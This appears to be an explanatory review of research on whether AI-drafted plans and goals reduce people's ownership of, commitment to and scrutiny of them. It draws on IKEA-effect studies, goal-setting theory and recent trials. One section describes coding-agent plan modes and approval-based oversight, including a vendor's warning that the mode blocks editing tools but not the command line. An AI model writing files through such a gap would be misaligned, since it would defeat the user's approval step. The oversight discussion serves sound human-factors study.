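# Whether AI-drafted plans weaken human ownership and scrutiny

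## What it means for an AI to draft a plan that a person approves

An AI-drafted plan is a goal, plan or decision for which an AI writes the first full version and a person then accepts, edits or rejects it. Such plans have become common with the spread of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimized but Unowned* that productivity apps such as Notion and Motion and coaching products such as BetterUp now write plans and goals for their users. Many coding agents, which use a language model to read and change software with little supervision, can also write out the changes they intend to make and wait for a programmer to approve them. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction want to know how AI drafting affects whether the person who approves a plan sticks to it, knows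 what is in it and looks for its mistakes.

Engineers were dividing decisions between people and machines long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a paper on sorting AI agents by risk, traces today's levels of autonomy to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) printed a later version in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors standard. The scale runs from a system that offers no help to one that acts without anyone's involvement. At one level near the middle, the system suggests a single course of action and leaves the rest to the person. At the next level up, it carries out the action itself once the person approves. The person sees much the same finished proposal at both levels, but approving it carelessly has different consequences.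 The FAA advised designers to go no higher than the first of these two levels for tasks with a lot of uncertainty and risk.

### A staffing plan

For example, the manager of a customer-support desk with fourteen staff might need a staffing plan for January, when she expects two weeks of heavy calls about returned goods. She types a paragraph into an AI system with the opening hours, the headcount and the dates of the peak, and asks for a plan. Half a minute later she has a complete one, with a rota for every day of the month, three temporary workers for the first fortnight, a limit on leave, and a fallback if more than two people are ill at once. The plan reads well. She moves one colleague off the late shift because he has an evening class, corrects the date of a public holiday, and signs it.

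If she had written the plan herself, she would have had to weigh, if only for a minute, the expense of temporary workers against the goodwill lost through overtime or the customers lost through shorter opening hours. She would have had to put the steps in order, settling the dates of the peak before promising anyone leave. Filling in the schedule would also have reminded her of constraints. When she reached the first Monday, she would have remembered that temps need a week of training before they can take calls. The AI's draft has them on the phones from day one and doesn't mention the training, which she never told the system about.

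A manager who approves an AI-drafted plan still has to read it, judge it and answer for it, but judging it is a different job from before. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They argued that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace part of it. A manager writing her own rota compares alternatives as she goes, but when she receives a drafted one, she judges a single option after the fact and doesn't see any options the system rejected.

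This makes some errors much easier to catch than others. A wrong holiday date is visible in the plan, but to notice the missing training week she has to redo some of the thinking that the draft spared her. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a paper on reviewing the plans of coding agents, describes the same difficulty in software, where a list of steps shows a reviewer what the agent intends to do but not which steps rest on guesses.

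### Ownership, commitment, understanding and scrutiny

The manager can be "engaged" with her plan in at least four senses, which researchers measure in different ways.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of legal ownership. Her employer treats the rota as hers because she signed it, but it may not feel like hers. Pierce and colleagues, who developed the theory in management research, propose that the feeling comes from controlling a thing, putting oneself into it and knowing it closely. Researchers measure it by asking people. Chi and colleagues compared personal goals that people wrote themselves with goals that an AI wrote for them. They measured ownership with four statements rated from 1 to 7, such as "I feel like these are *my* goals", and asked about authorship separately, on a slider from 0 to 100. The answers can differ, since a person may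 know that someone else wrote a plan and still regard it as their own.

Commitment is the determination to pursue a goal or plan. In 2014, Howard Klein and colleagues published a four-question survey to measure it, which Ohio State University hosts. The survey asks how committed and how dedicated people are, how much they care, and how far they have chosen to be committed, with answers from "not at all" to "extremely". Klein's group defines commitment as a bond that a person chooses, involving dedication to a thing and responsibility for it. Because responsibility is close in meaning to ownership, some of the correlation between commitment and ownership scores may come from the wording. Later action is a better test. Chi and colleagues return to people after two weeks and ask whether they have taken at least one concrete step towards each goal, and what it was. The answers are still self-reported,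 but an action is harder to misreport than a feeling. For the manager, the equivalent would be checking whether the desk is still using the new rota in the third week of January.

Understanding a plan means being able to say what it will do, why, and what it assumes. Self-ratings are a very poor substitute for testing this, because fluent text can leave readers feeling that they have grasped it. Felder and colleagues ask participants to rate their own understanding and also to answer three questions with the plan closed. Two questions are about the software that the plan would change. The third is about how the plan handles a particular requirement, and the researchers mark the answer against the plan that participant accepted. Recall is narrower than understanding, since the manager might recite Thursday's whole rota without being able to explain why it has five people on it.

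Scrutiny is critical checking, and researchers measure it by the flaws people find, the questions they ask or the changes they make. Counting flaws is the clearest measure, but it requires knowing where the flaws are, so experimenters often plant them. Counting changes is easier but can mislead. The manager made two sensible changes, but neither addressed the premise that will make her plan fail. Felder and colleagues address this problem by counting each request a reviewer makes, classifying its purpose, and checking whether it was included in the accepted plan. The lowest level of scrutiny is rubber-stamping, which means approving without checking. The aim is calibrated trust, which means trusting a plan when it is good and distrusting it when it is flawed. Constant suspicion doesn't achieve this, since a reviewer who rejects everything has learned as little about the plan as one who accepts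 everything.

Commitment, understanding, ownership and scrutiny often occur separately. People stick firmly to diets they couldn't explain, and an engineer can understand a reorganisation in detail but have no intention of going along with it. In everyday cases, people may have both ownership and scrutiny, only one, or neither. This pair causes the most trouble because it is natural to assume that someone who feels a plan is theirs will check it.

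| | High scrutiny | Low scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| **High ownership** | A couple plan their own wedding dinner and check every dish against the guests' allergies | A traveller builds her own itinerary, loves it, and books it without noticing a 25-minute connection |
| **Low ownership** | A parent reads the school's plan for a mountain trip and asks who is carrying the first-aid kit | A driver follows the satnav's route without looking at it |

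The manager could belong in any of these categories. Her signature and two edits don't show which, because she could have made the edits after reading the plan carefully or after glancing at it and noticing a familiar name.

### Who is approving, and for what

How much each of the four matters depends on what happens after the person approves the plan. If the manager will run the rota herself, persuading people to swap shifts and sticking to decisions about leave when they complain, then commitment matters most. A plan like this achieves nothing unless someone acts on it and keeps doing so when it becomes inconvenient, so a decent rota that she enforces may well work better than an excellent one that she neglects.

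Suppose instead that the AI has access to the scheduling system and the temp agency's booking page, and that her approval starts it carrying out the plan. Her determination then hardly matters, because the software will send out the shifts and book the temps whether or not she cares about the plan. It may also book untrained temps as readily as trained ones. Her scrutiny when she approves the plan is therefore the main, and possibly last, protection against the missing week.

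Someone also has to answer for the result. If the phones go unanswered in January, a regional director who neither ran the rota nor authorised the AI's part in it may have to explain why. Above all, that person needs to understand what the plan was supposed to do, what it assumed, and who accepted the assumption. There is a separate legal and philosophical dispute about how much they must know before an approval counts as oversight. In a small firm, one person may carry out the plan, authorise the AI's part of it and answer for the whole, which makes it easy to miss that these are separate jobs.

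Coding agents have a feature called plan mode, in which the agent writes a plan and waits for the user's approval before it acts. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but in most set-ups it cannot edit the source code until the user approves. *Permission modes*, a page in the product's documentation, lists the user's options. The user can approve the plan and then review each edit, send the agent back to keep planning, or open the plan in a text editor and rewrite parts of it. The user can also approve the plan and switch to "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place, so that one approval replaces many smaller ones later.

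Other companies' versions differ in detail. In Cursor's *Plan mode*, the plan opens as an editable file, and work starts when the user clicks "Build". xAI's *Plan Mode* lets users comment on single lines and shows them the plan for review even if they have told the agent to approve everything else automatically. xAI recommends the mode for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and suggests skipping it for renames and obvious fixes. The company also warns that the mode blocks the agent's editing tools but not the command line, through which the agent can still write to files.

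*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles that a user can take, each with less control over the plan than the last. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator edits the agent's draft directly. A consultant can only ask for changes, which the agent then works into a new draft. An approver, despite the name, doesn't approve the plan. The agent displays it for information and comes back only when it is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action. An observer can only watch and use an emergency switch. By this scheme, the user of plan mode is a collaborator or a consultant while reviewing the plan, and may become something like an approver right after accepting it. Feng and colleagues warn about rubber-stamping by approvers in particular, who may stop paying attention between requests.

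### Two statistics

Experiments on these questions usually report an effect size, written *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) within the groups. Suppose people who wrote their own plans rate their commitment at an average of 5.5 out of 7, people with AI-drafted plans average 4.9, and the standard deviation in both groups is 1.2. Then *d* = (5.5 − 4.9) / 1.2 = 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of the people who wrote their own plans are above the other group's average. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Small effects take many people to detect. Chi and colleagues calculated that they needed 176 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.3.

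Mediation analysis estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third variable. In the invented example, AI drafting lowers commitment by 0.6 points. Suppose it also lowers ownership by 1 point, and that among people with the same kind of plan, each extra point of ownership goes with 0.4 points more commitment. The effect through ownership is then 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 points, or two thirds of the total, and the remaining 0.2 is the direct effect. The share through ownership can exceed 100% if the direct effect is to raise commitment.

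The 0.4 is the least reliable part of the calculation, because an experimenter can randomly assign who gets an AI-drafted plan but not who feels ownership of it. People who cared about the goal from the start may score high on both scales, and the calculation would then attribute to ownership an effect that came from caring about the goal.

### Two opposed expectations

Letting an AI write the first draft of a plan could weaken people's sense of ownership of it, their scrutiny of it, or both. Theories of ownership and self-directed motivation tie effort to the sense that a thing is one's own, which suggests that people will neglect a plan that doesn't feel like theirs. Goal-setting theory gives some reason to doubt this. According to Chi and colleagues, it predicts that a clear, well-built goal will raise people's confidence whoever wrote it, and an AI may well write better goals than most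 people do.

The other expectation is that people judge a plan more objectively when it doesn't feel like their own. They take no pride in it and wouldn't lose hours of their own work by rejecting it, and people tend to check their own work less critically than other people's. On this view, the manager is more likely to notice that a training week is missing from an AI-drafted rota than from one she wrote herself.

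Both expectations could be right, because the first concerns carrying out a plan and the second concerns checking it. If so, anything that makes the manager feel the rota is hers, such as writing the first version herself, could help her stick to it but also make her a worse critic of it. She could also end up like the satnav driver, neither feeling that the plan is hers nor checking it. Being unattached to a plan removes a reason to defend it but doesn't give anyone a reason to read it closely, and this can easily happen when a complete, fluent draft arrives at the end of a long day. Testing the first expectation requires looking at what happens to the rota by the third week of January, while testing the second requires looking at whether anyone asks, before the temps arrive, how long it takes to train them.

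## How making something creates ownership and commitment

Before AI could draft plans, psychologists were already studying why people especially value things they make, and when people will work towards a goal someone else has set. Their findings are the main reason to expect that people will neglect an AI-drafted plan. However, most of the experiments used objects such as storage boxes and paper cranes, or targets that one person gave another, so they apply to a staffing plan only by analogy, and in places the analogy is loose.

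### Control, knowledge and investment

Adults can feel that ideas, projects and teams are theirs, just as they do with physical objects. Young children can feel this way too. In *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, an early working paper, Pierce, Dirks and Kostova cite the psychologist Susan Isaacs, who observed in the 1930s that young children regarded a nursery rhyme as theirs if they had heard it first, and nobody else was allowed to sing it without permission. Pierce and colleagues expected this feeling of ownership to make people take responsibility and accept sacrifices, but also to make some managers unwilling to share information or decisions.

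In *The State of Psychological Ownership* (2003), the same researchers traced the feeling of ownership to three motives: wanting to have an effect on the world, to express who one is, and to have a place of one's own. *Toward a theory of psychological ownership in organizations* (2001) describes three routes to ownership, which are more useful for thinking about AI-drafted plans: controlling a thing, knowing it intimately, and investing oneself in it. People can do all of these with things they didn't make, as tenants do with a garden, but making something usually involves all three at once.

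Someone who approves a finished plan has full authority over it but makes few of the decisions. The manager of the support desk can reject the January rota, change any line or ask for another, but she hasn't decided every shift, as an author would have. How much choice people exercise seems to matter. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring IKEA effect in self-expressive mass customization*, found that consumers valued a product more when a design toolkit gave them more options, because they could express themselves through it. If the AI had asked the manager to choose between temporary workers and overtime before it wrote the plan, she would have exercised some of that choice. A right to edit probably creates less ownership if she never uses it, because she puts nothing of herself into the plan.

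Reading a plan gives her some knowledge of it, but not the kind that comes from trying four people on a Thursday and finding that they weren't enough. She can still gain that knowledge after approval, and if she runs the rota for three weeks and answers complaints about it every day, she may end up knowing it better than many authors know their own plans. The theory therefore implies that her sense of ownership could be lowest on the day she signs and grow with use, provided she doesn't abandon the rota first. A study that measures ownership minutes after people receive a draft would miss this growth.

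A finished draft probably weakens investment of the self most, because it spares people the time, effort and thought that an author puts in. Some investment remains, since the user still has to write an instruction. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024), 31 people produced short stories of 150 to 200 words, partly with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. On a scale from 1 to 7, average ownership was 1.80 when people had to give the model only three words, 3.90 when they had to write at least 50, and 4.57 when they had to write at least 150. Even when people typed as many words as the story contained, they felt less ownership than when they wrote the story themselves, which averaged 6.29.

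Researchers may struggle to tell which of the three losses causes the harm. In doctoral research on teams and the products they make, Goncalves found that the three kinds of experience merged into a single factor at the team level.

### The IKEA effect

The best-known experiments on how making an object affects its value to the maker are in *The IKEA effect*. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) named the effect after the Swedish company whose furniture arrives in parts. They measured value with real money. In most of the experiments, participants bid what they would pay for an object, and the researchers then drew a price at random. Only participants who had bid at least that much bought the object, and they paid the drawn price. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the object is worth to them.

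In one experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain black IKEA storage box or inspected one that was already assembled. The builders bid an average of $0.78 for the box, 63% more than the inspectors' $0.48 (*d* ≈ 0.6). They also liked it more, rating it 3.81 on a seven-point scale, while the inspectors rated it 2.50. The kit allowed no customization, so the builders didn't bid more because they had tailored the box to their tastes.

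The researchers then had people in a student centre fold origami frogs and cranes. The folders bid 23 cents for their own work. Other people offered 5 cents for the same origami, and a separate group offered 27 cents for origami by experts. To check whether folders knew their cranes were poor and were just fond of them, Norton and colleagues asked another 14 students what the average student would bid for their crane. The guesses averaged 21 cents, slightly more than the 19 cents these students bid themselves. The students seem to have believed that their cranes were good, which is worrying for anyone who has to check their own work.

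Effort alone didn't produce the effect. In an experiment with 118 students, some received a small finished Lego model, some built one, and some built one and then took it apart. Each student bid against a partner for both their own set and the partner's, and the higher bidder paid and took the set home.

| What the participant did | Bid on own set | Bid on partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it ready-made | $0.32 | $0.26 |
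| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the builders whose models were still intact bid significantly more for their own set than for their partner's. The people who took theirs apart had handled the pieces for longer, so time spent handling them can't alone explain the higher bids.

In the last experiment, 39 people assembled storage boxes, but the researchers stopped half of them before the final two steps. Those who finished bid $1.46 for their boxes. Those who were stopped bid $0.59, even though they had all the parts and could easily have finished at home. Norton and colleagues conclude that labour raises value when it succeeds, because people enjoy seeing evidence of their own competence. This is weaker evidence than the Lego experiment. An unfinished box is a slightly worse product, and no group received a ready-made box, so the result shows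 that finishing adds value but not that partial assembly adds none.

### Replications and their limits

Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, repeated Norton and colleagues' work in Germany with 103 students and bracelets woven from small rubber bands. They also measured psychological ownership, which the earlier work had not. Some students made a bracelet, while a comparison group picked one of three ready-made bracelets and wrote an essay about their thoughts and feelings while inspecting it. Those who made a bracelet bid €1.65 for it on average, compared with €0.29 in the comparison group, and their ownership scores averaged 3.77, compared with 1.58. The difference in bids was very large (*d* of about 1.6), though each of these groups had only 19 people. The result gives some reason to doubt that choosing from a few AI drafts and reflecting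 on the choice will make a plan feel like one's own.

In Sarstedt and colleagues' mediation analysis, ownership accounted for a little over half of the difference in bids, though such estimates are uncertain. Taking the bracelet apart cut bids from €2.06 to €0.66. Interrupting people halfway lowered the average bid to €1.53, but this drop wasn't statistically significant, and the interrupted students still reported much more ownership than those who had chosen a ready-made bracelet. The evidence that destroying the work removes most of its value is therefore stronger than the evidence that unfinished work counts for nothing.

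Experiments with children suggest that finishing something can matter more than doing all of it. In *When and how does labour lead to love?*, Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood had children at a science museum stick pieces onto foam monsters. Five- and six-year-olds valued the monster they had built more than an identical one, as did a second group of that age, but three- and four-year-olds didn't. In a further test, some five- and six-year-olds attached the last five pieces to a half-completed monster, while others attached all ten. Both groups came to value their monsters about equally.

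Children valued a monster they had made more than an identical one even when Marsh and colleagues told them that theirs would stay on the museum wall. The 64 children divided gold coins between toys to show what each was worth. Over the session, their own monster gained 0.92 coins on average and the identical one lost 0.06. Whether they had built all of their monster or half of it made no detectable difference. Marsh and colleagues suggest that a thing people make becomes part of how they see themselves, largely regardless of how much work they put in. By analogy, a manager who completes the last third of an AI's rota might feel that all of it is hers. However, the study compared small groups of children who spent only a minute or two on the task, and it may have missed a real difference between them.

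Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, gathered 55 studies of the IKEA effect with 5,454 participants, and notes that many support it strongly while others find a weak effect or none. Some of the studies she reviews involve music playlists, presentations and software, so the product doesn't have to be physical. She also describes experiments by Wiecek and colleagues in which participants had little to do because a 3D printer made the product. Taking part made people value products used for pleasure more, but not practical ones. Norton's storage boxes were also practical, but people assembled them by hand. Perhaps people need to do real work on a practical object before they grow attached to it. If so, they may not grow attached to a staffing plan they requested in one paragraph.

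Some of the added value may come from owning a thing rather than making it. *Owning leads to valuing* (2023), a meta-analysis of 26 samples and 3,024 people, found that merely owning a thing makes people value it more. The average effect was about 0.57, on a scale very close to *d*. Giving the manager formal responsibility for the rota might therefore make her value it somewhat more, whoever wrote it.

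None of these experiments measured persistence. A student who bids 30 cents extra for a box shows that she likes it, but she may not still be using it in three weeks. The closest evidence is a study by Atakan, Bagozzi and Yoon, cited by Sarstedt and colleagues, which found that people who helped make a product rated it more highly partly because they felt emotionally committed to it. Research on goals provides better evidence about persistence.

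### Why a goal needs commitment

Goal-setting theory, which the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed, began with a comparison between people who had a specific, high goal and people who were just urged to do their best. In Locke's doctoral research, those with the specific goal solved more arithmetic problems, made more toys and formed more words from anagrams. Latham (2001) recalls finding an answer in this research after managers in the pulpwood industry asked him how to make their workers more productive. In his own survey data from the industry, goal setting was also associated with more wood cut per employee hour.

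According to the theory, a goal improves performance by directing people's attention, increasing their effort, keeping them at the task and prompting them to look for better methods. Chi and colleagues say this depends on commitment, feedback, ability, confidence in one's ability, and the complexity of the task. Commitment matters because a goal works by making people dissatisfied when they fall short of it. For example, if a manager's plan sets a target of answering 90% of calls within two minutes and her team manages only 70% on the first Monday, she will look for extra staff if she has accepted the target, but not if she hasn't, however precisely the AI worded it.

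In a 1999 meta-analysis, Howard Klein and colleagues found that people who were more committed to a goal performed better, and that the link was stronger for difficult goals. This makes sense because almost anyone will meet an easy target, while a hard one gives people repeated opportunities to give up. So weak commitment does more harm to an ambitious AI-drafted plan than to a modest one.

Commitment to a plan is only as useful as the plan itself. *Good scholarship, goal setting and scholars gone wild*, a critics' reply to Locke and Latham, compares goal setting to a potent medication that can do systematic harm as well as good and needs careful prescription. If putting temps on the phones from day one is a bad plan, a manager who is determined to do it will do more damage than one who doesn't much care.

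### The dispute between Latham and Erez

Researchers have disagreed about whether helping to set a goal makes people more committed to it or improves their performance. According to *It was science at its best*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), Latham held that it made no substantial difference to either. Miriam Erez, an Israeli psychologist, held that people perform better when they have accepted a goal after discussing it in a group. Both had experiments to support their views.

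With Locke as mediator, Latham and Erez settled their disagreement by looking for differences in method between their studies and designing experiments together to test which ones mattered. Latham, Erez and Locke published the results in 1988. Much of the disagreement came from what the experimenters had said when they assigned a goal. Latham's had given people a reason for the goal, while Erez's had curtly told them what to achieve. People who were given a reason for their assigned goal did about as well as people who had helped set theirs, and people who were curtly assigned a goal did worse.

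This is probably the most encouraging result for AI-drafted plans in the older literature. It means that people can work hard for a goal they neither wrote nor negotiated, and that a couple of sentences of explanation can make much of the difference. The AI's rota limits leave in January but gives no reason. If the AI had added that returns peak in the first fortnight and that each absence then lengthens the queue, the manager might have defended the limit when her staff complained. A vague phrase like "optimising coverage" would hardly have helped her.

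This result may not apply to goals written by an AI system. The participants in these experiments got their goals from a person who wanted something from them, whereas an AI system has no authority over its user and no stake in the outcome. Chi and colleagues also treat AI authorship as a new kind of source, separate from the self-set, jointly set and assigned goals that Locke and Latham distinguish. A reason given by an AI system may therefore motivate people less than one given by a supervisor.

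Discussion can also bring out information that the drafter lacks, whereas an explanation only passes on what the drafter knows. If the manager had worked out the rota with a colleague, one of them would quite possibly have mentioned that temps need a week of training. The manager knew this and the drafter didn't, so she could receive a complete and honest explanation of the rota, commit to it wholeheartedly, and still have nobody trained on the first Monday.

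### How an outside goal becomes one's own

In 1999, Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot proposed that people put more sustained effort into goals that fit their lasting interests and values, and so achieve more of them. They called this fit self-concordance and measured it by asking people to list their personal goals and rate how much they pursued each one for four reasons: because someone else wanted them to, because they would feel guilty otherwise, because they believed in it, and because they enjoyed it. The score is the sum of the last two ratings minus the sum of the first two.

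The participants had written all of these goals themselves, so the differences in their scores show that people can write a goal without fully endorsing it. A student may write "get into medical school" and be pursuing it entirely for her parents. People can also gradually come to agree with a rule or goal that someone else set, and follow it for that reason. Self-determination theory, the account of motivation on which Sheldon and Elliot drew, calls this internalisation. A new nurse may fill in incident reports because the ward sister insists, and a few years later do it unasked because she has seen a report prevent a second accident.

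An AI that drafts goals from what a person has told it about her life could get the content right, and she may still not care about them. Chi and colleagues point out that a goal may feel imposed even when it expresses someone's values, while a mundane goal may feel like her own because she wrote it. They expect the feeling of ownership to lead to a sense of acting freely. The form of a message can matter even when its content is trivial. They cite work by Kim and Song in which people completed more daily tasks when the reminders were recordings of their own voice instead of a generic alert.

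This research predicts that the staffing manager will care less about a rota that arrives complete than about one she wrote, and least of all about one that comes without reasons and that she signs unread. It also suggests that she could regain some of that commitment without writing the rota from scratch. The AI could explain each constraint and leave her the last decisions, and she could tell her staff in her own words why the plan suits the desk. The evidence for these remedies varies in quality. Support for giving reasons comes from experiments that two researchers with opposing views designed together, while support for leaving the last steps to the user comes mainly from experiments with foam monsters. Measuring the size of the loss would require trials in which an AI writes people's goals.

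## Whether people commit to goals an AI wrote for them

Chi and colleagues ran what is probably the most direct trial of whether people pursue goals an AI wrote for them. In early 2026, they recruited 470 US adults online, excluding anyone who had already made New Year's resolutions so that nobody arrived with goals ready. They preregistered the trial, putting their predictions and main analyses on record before collecting any data.

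### Copying out an AI's goals

All participants first wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including where their time and energy had gone and what had felt rewarding or frustrating. The researchers then split them at random into two groups. One group read a paragraph about SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model turned each person's reflection into three goals of the same length, written in the first person. These participants couldn't change the goals and had to retype them word for word, so that both groups typed a similar amount.

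The AI wrote much better goals by the SMART standard. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored all 1,410 goals from 1 to 5. People's own goals averaged 3.70 and the AI's averaged 4.69 (*d* = 2.26). Because an AI judge might be biased toward AI writing, Chi and colleagues also had four people rate 90 of the goals. These human ratings showed a slightly larger gap.

Participants then rated the goals from 1 to 7. In the table, a positive *d* means that people who wrote their own goals gave higher ratings.

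| Rating | Wrote their own goals | Received AI-written goals | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of achieving the goal | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 | −0.15 (not significant) |

The differences in ownership and commitment are very large for this kind of research. Chi and colleagues predicted both differences, but they also expected the AI's goals to make people at least as confident of success, as goal-setting theory predicts. Instead, people felt less able to achieve the AI's goals even though they found them easier, perhaps because they doubted they would try.

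People who received AI-written goals reported an average commitment a little above the neutral point of 4. Their sense of ownership varied much more than the other group's, with a standard deviation of 1.90 compared with 0.86, so some of them probably felt that goals they had merely copied out were fully theirs. On the separate authorship slider, they credited themselves with an average of 36 points out of 100, possibly because the goals drew on their own reflections.

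### Two weeks later

After two weeks, 332 of the participants came back, in almost equal proportions from the two groups. Chi and colleagues first asked them to write down what they remembered of their goals. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, compared the answers with the original goals and scored whether people had the right topic and whether they included details such as amounts, deadlines and actions. People who had written their own goals did better on both.

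Chi and colleagues find this notable because the AI's goals contained more numbers and dates, which could have served as reminders. But more details also mean more to forget, so the result for topics is more convincing. Even that result may not be purely an effect of writing on memory. People who wrote their own goals also said they had done more about them, and someone who has worked on a goal for two weeks has had more reasons to think about it.

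Among participants who had written their own goals, 72.8% then reported acting on two or more of the three, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. The averages were 1.95 and 1.43 goals. That difference (*d* ≈ 0.55) is about half the size of the initial difference in commitment, but it is still substantial, even though the AI-written goals had scored much higher on quality.

The gap in commitment had narrowed only slightly, to 5.67 for people who wrote their own goals against 4.35 for those given the AI's. The first group had lost some of its early enthusiasm, while the second group's commitment had hardly changed. Chi and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, with commitment to the AI's goals already too low to drop much further. But 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 leaves plenty of room to fall. It seems more likely that New Year enthusiasm fades and that the second group had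 less of it to lose.

After two weeks, participants' sense of ownership of the AI's goals averaged 4.23, almost exactly where it began. In theory, people can come to feel that a plan is theirs by using it, but on average that didn't happen here. Two weeks is a short time, though, and many participants had barely used the goals.

### People who doubt themselves

Before the experiment, participants completed a questionnaire on general self-efficacy, the belief that one can usually do what one sets out to do. Having an AI write people's goals reduced their commitment by lowering their sense of ownership, and this effect was larger for those with low self-efficacy. Chi and colleagues estimated the loss at 1.57 points for someone one standard deviation below the average in self-efficacy, about 55% more than the 1.01 points for someone one standard deviation above it.

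They find this troubling because older research suggests that people who doubt themselves are the most likely to want an AI's help with their goals. Their trial couldn't confirm that, since people were assigned the AI's goals at random and didn't have to ask for them. Self-efficacy also made only a modest difference. Allowing for it explained another 1.5% of the variation in ownership and 0.7% of the variation in commitment, and it didn't detectably change how much AI authorship lowered people's confidence in reaching their goals. Confident people also lost a good deal of commitment. Designers of coaching apps therefore have some reason to be careful with users who doubt themselves, but shouldn't assume that confident users will commit to whatever goals the app writes.

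### How much ownership explains

Chi and colleagues conclude that the goals the AI wrote failed to motivate people because the goals didn't feel like their own. In the mediation analysis, ownership accounted for 84% to 108% of the effects on commitment, importance and confidence, and goal quality accounted for none of them.

The ownership figures are weaker evidence than they look. Participants rated ownership and commitment within minutes of each other, on similar scales, and one ownership statement described a strong personal connection to the goals. Someone committed to a goal would surely tend to agree with that. The quality result is also weak evidence. The AI's goals were so uniformly well built that their quality scores had a standard deviation of only 0.14, which makes it very hard to separate the effect of quality from that of AI authorship.

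Whether people acted on their goals two weeks later is a better test. Ownership accounted for only 32% of the loss in action, which would leave about two thirds to other causes. The 32% figure is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect through ownership ran from almost zero to about twice the estimate.

Chi and colleagues argue that the direction of cause and effect is clear because they measured ownership before anyone had a chance to act. This timing rules out the possibility that acting on a goal created the early feeling of ownership, but something else could still have caused both. Suppose a woman has already enrolled on a bookkeeping course that starts in January. If she writes her own goals, she will probably include the course, feel that the goal is hers and turn up to the first class, all because she had enrolled. If her reflection didn't mention the course,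 the AI couldn't have included it.

The example also suggests another explanation, that the AI may have chosen goals people didn't especially want. It had seen little more than a short account of their year. A goal scores higher on the SMART criteria if it has a deadline and a measurable result, but it can have both and still be wrong for the person. For the importance rating, people judged whether each goal reflected what they truly wanted, and the AI's goals did much worse. People who wrote their own goals chose the subject as well as the words, so the trial can't show which mattered.

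The measure of action relied on participants' own reports, which nobody checked, and people may find it more embarrassing to admit neglecting a goal they wrote than one a computer gave them. Vague goals may also have been easier to satisfy, since almost any walk counts as a step towards getting fitter. If the goal is to walk for half an hour on four days a week, it is more obvious when someone hasn't started.

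In other respects, Chi and colleagues tested an unusually unwelcoming form of AI drafting. Participants knew that an AI had written the goals and couldn't reject or change them. The researchers instructed GPT-5.2 only to write three goals, so it gave no reasons for its choices, although in older research on assigned goals, people's responses depended heavily on whether they were given a reason. The researchers say that making people retype the goals should, if anything, have reduced the loss. It could also have increased it, because copying out someone else's resolution can feel a little like a punishment.

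The trial's main limitation is that no group received goals written by another person. People might have committed similarly little to three compulsory goals from a life coach who had read 100 words about their year. The trial gives strong evidence that people commit less to goals that an AI chooses, writes and imposes on them without explanation, but it is much less clear how much of this is due to the AI.

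### Chatbots that leave the goal to the user

Two other trials tested AI systems that helped people develop their own goals. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) had 543 people in the UK set a personal goal, such as running a marathon or learning to program, with one of five chatbots. Participants also wrote an if-then plan, which ties an action to a time, place or event that will prompt it.

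The simplest chatbot explained what makes a good goal and plan, then recorded what people typed. A second led them through a fixed script one step at a time. A third used the same steps but had GPT-4o suggest three examples that fitted the person's goal. A fourth replaced the suggestions with feedback, asking follow-up questions until the goal had a date and a measurable result. The fifth combined guidance, suggestions and feedback.

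Feedback improved the goals most. On a scale from 0 to 4, average specificity was 2.15 with the form, 2.74 with the fixed script and 3.41 with the feedback chatbot. Adding only suggestions to the script did not improve the goals. The full chatbot produced the most specific goals, at 3.62, and raised the quality of if-then plans from 0.85 to 3.24 out of 4.

People were no more committed to their goals with the full chatbot than with the form. Average commitment was 3.96 out of 5 with the chatbot and 4.22 with the form. Schimpf and colleagues report a non-significant overall effect of −0.10, but their averages differ by 0.26. With more than 100 people in each group and spreads of about 0.6, a gap that large would normally be significant, so it is hard to tell whether commitment stayed level or fell. The intention to act clearly fell, from 5.87 out of 7 with the form to 5.22 with the full chatbot.

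These participants had chosen their goals and answered the questions themselves, so an imposed goal can't explain the drop. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that making a goal specific may have shown people how much work it would take. It is easier to intend to learn Python than to intend to study it for an hour every weekday at seven in the morning. They also suggest that the more elaborate chatbots may have made people feel less in control. If the first explanation is right, a lower intention to act isn't necessarily bad, since a person may be better off abandoning an unsuitable goal before starting.

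Another possible reason for Chi and colleagues' results is that the AI-written goals put people off by being far more specific than their own. But participants thought the AI's goals were less difficult, which counts against this. Specificity is therefore unlikely to explain most of such a large loss, though it could explain some of it.

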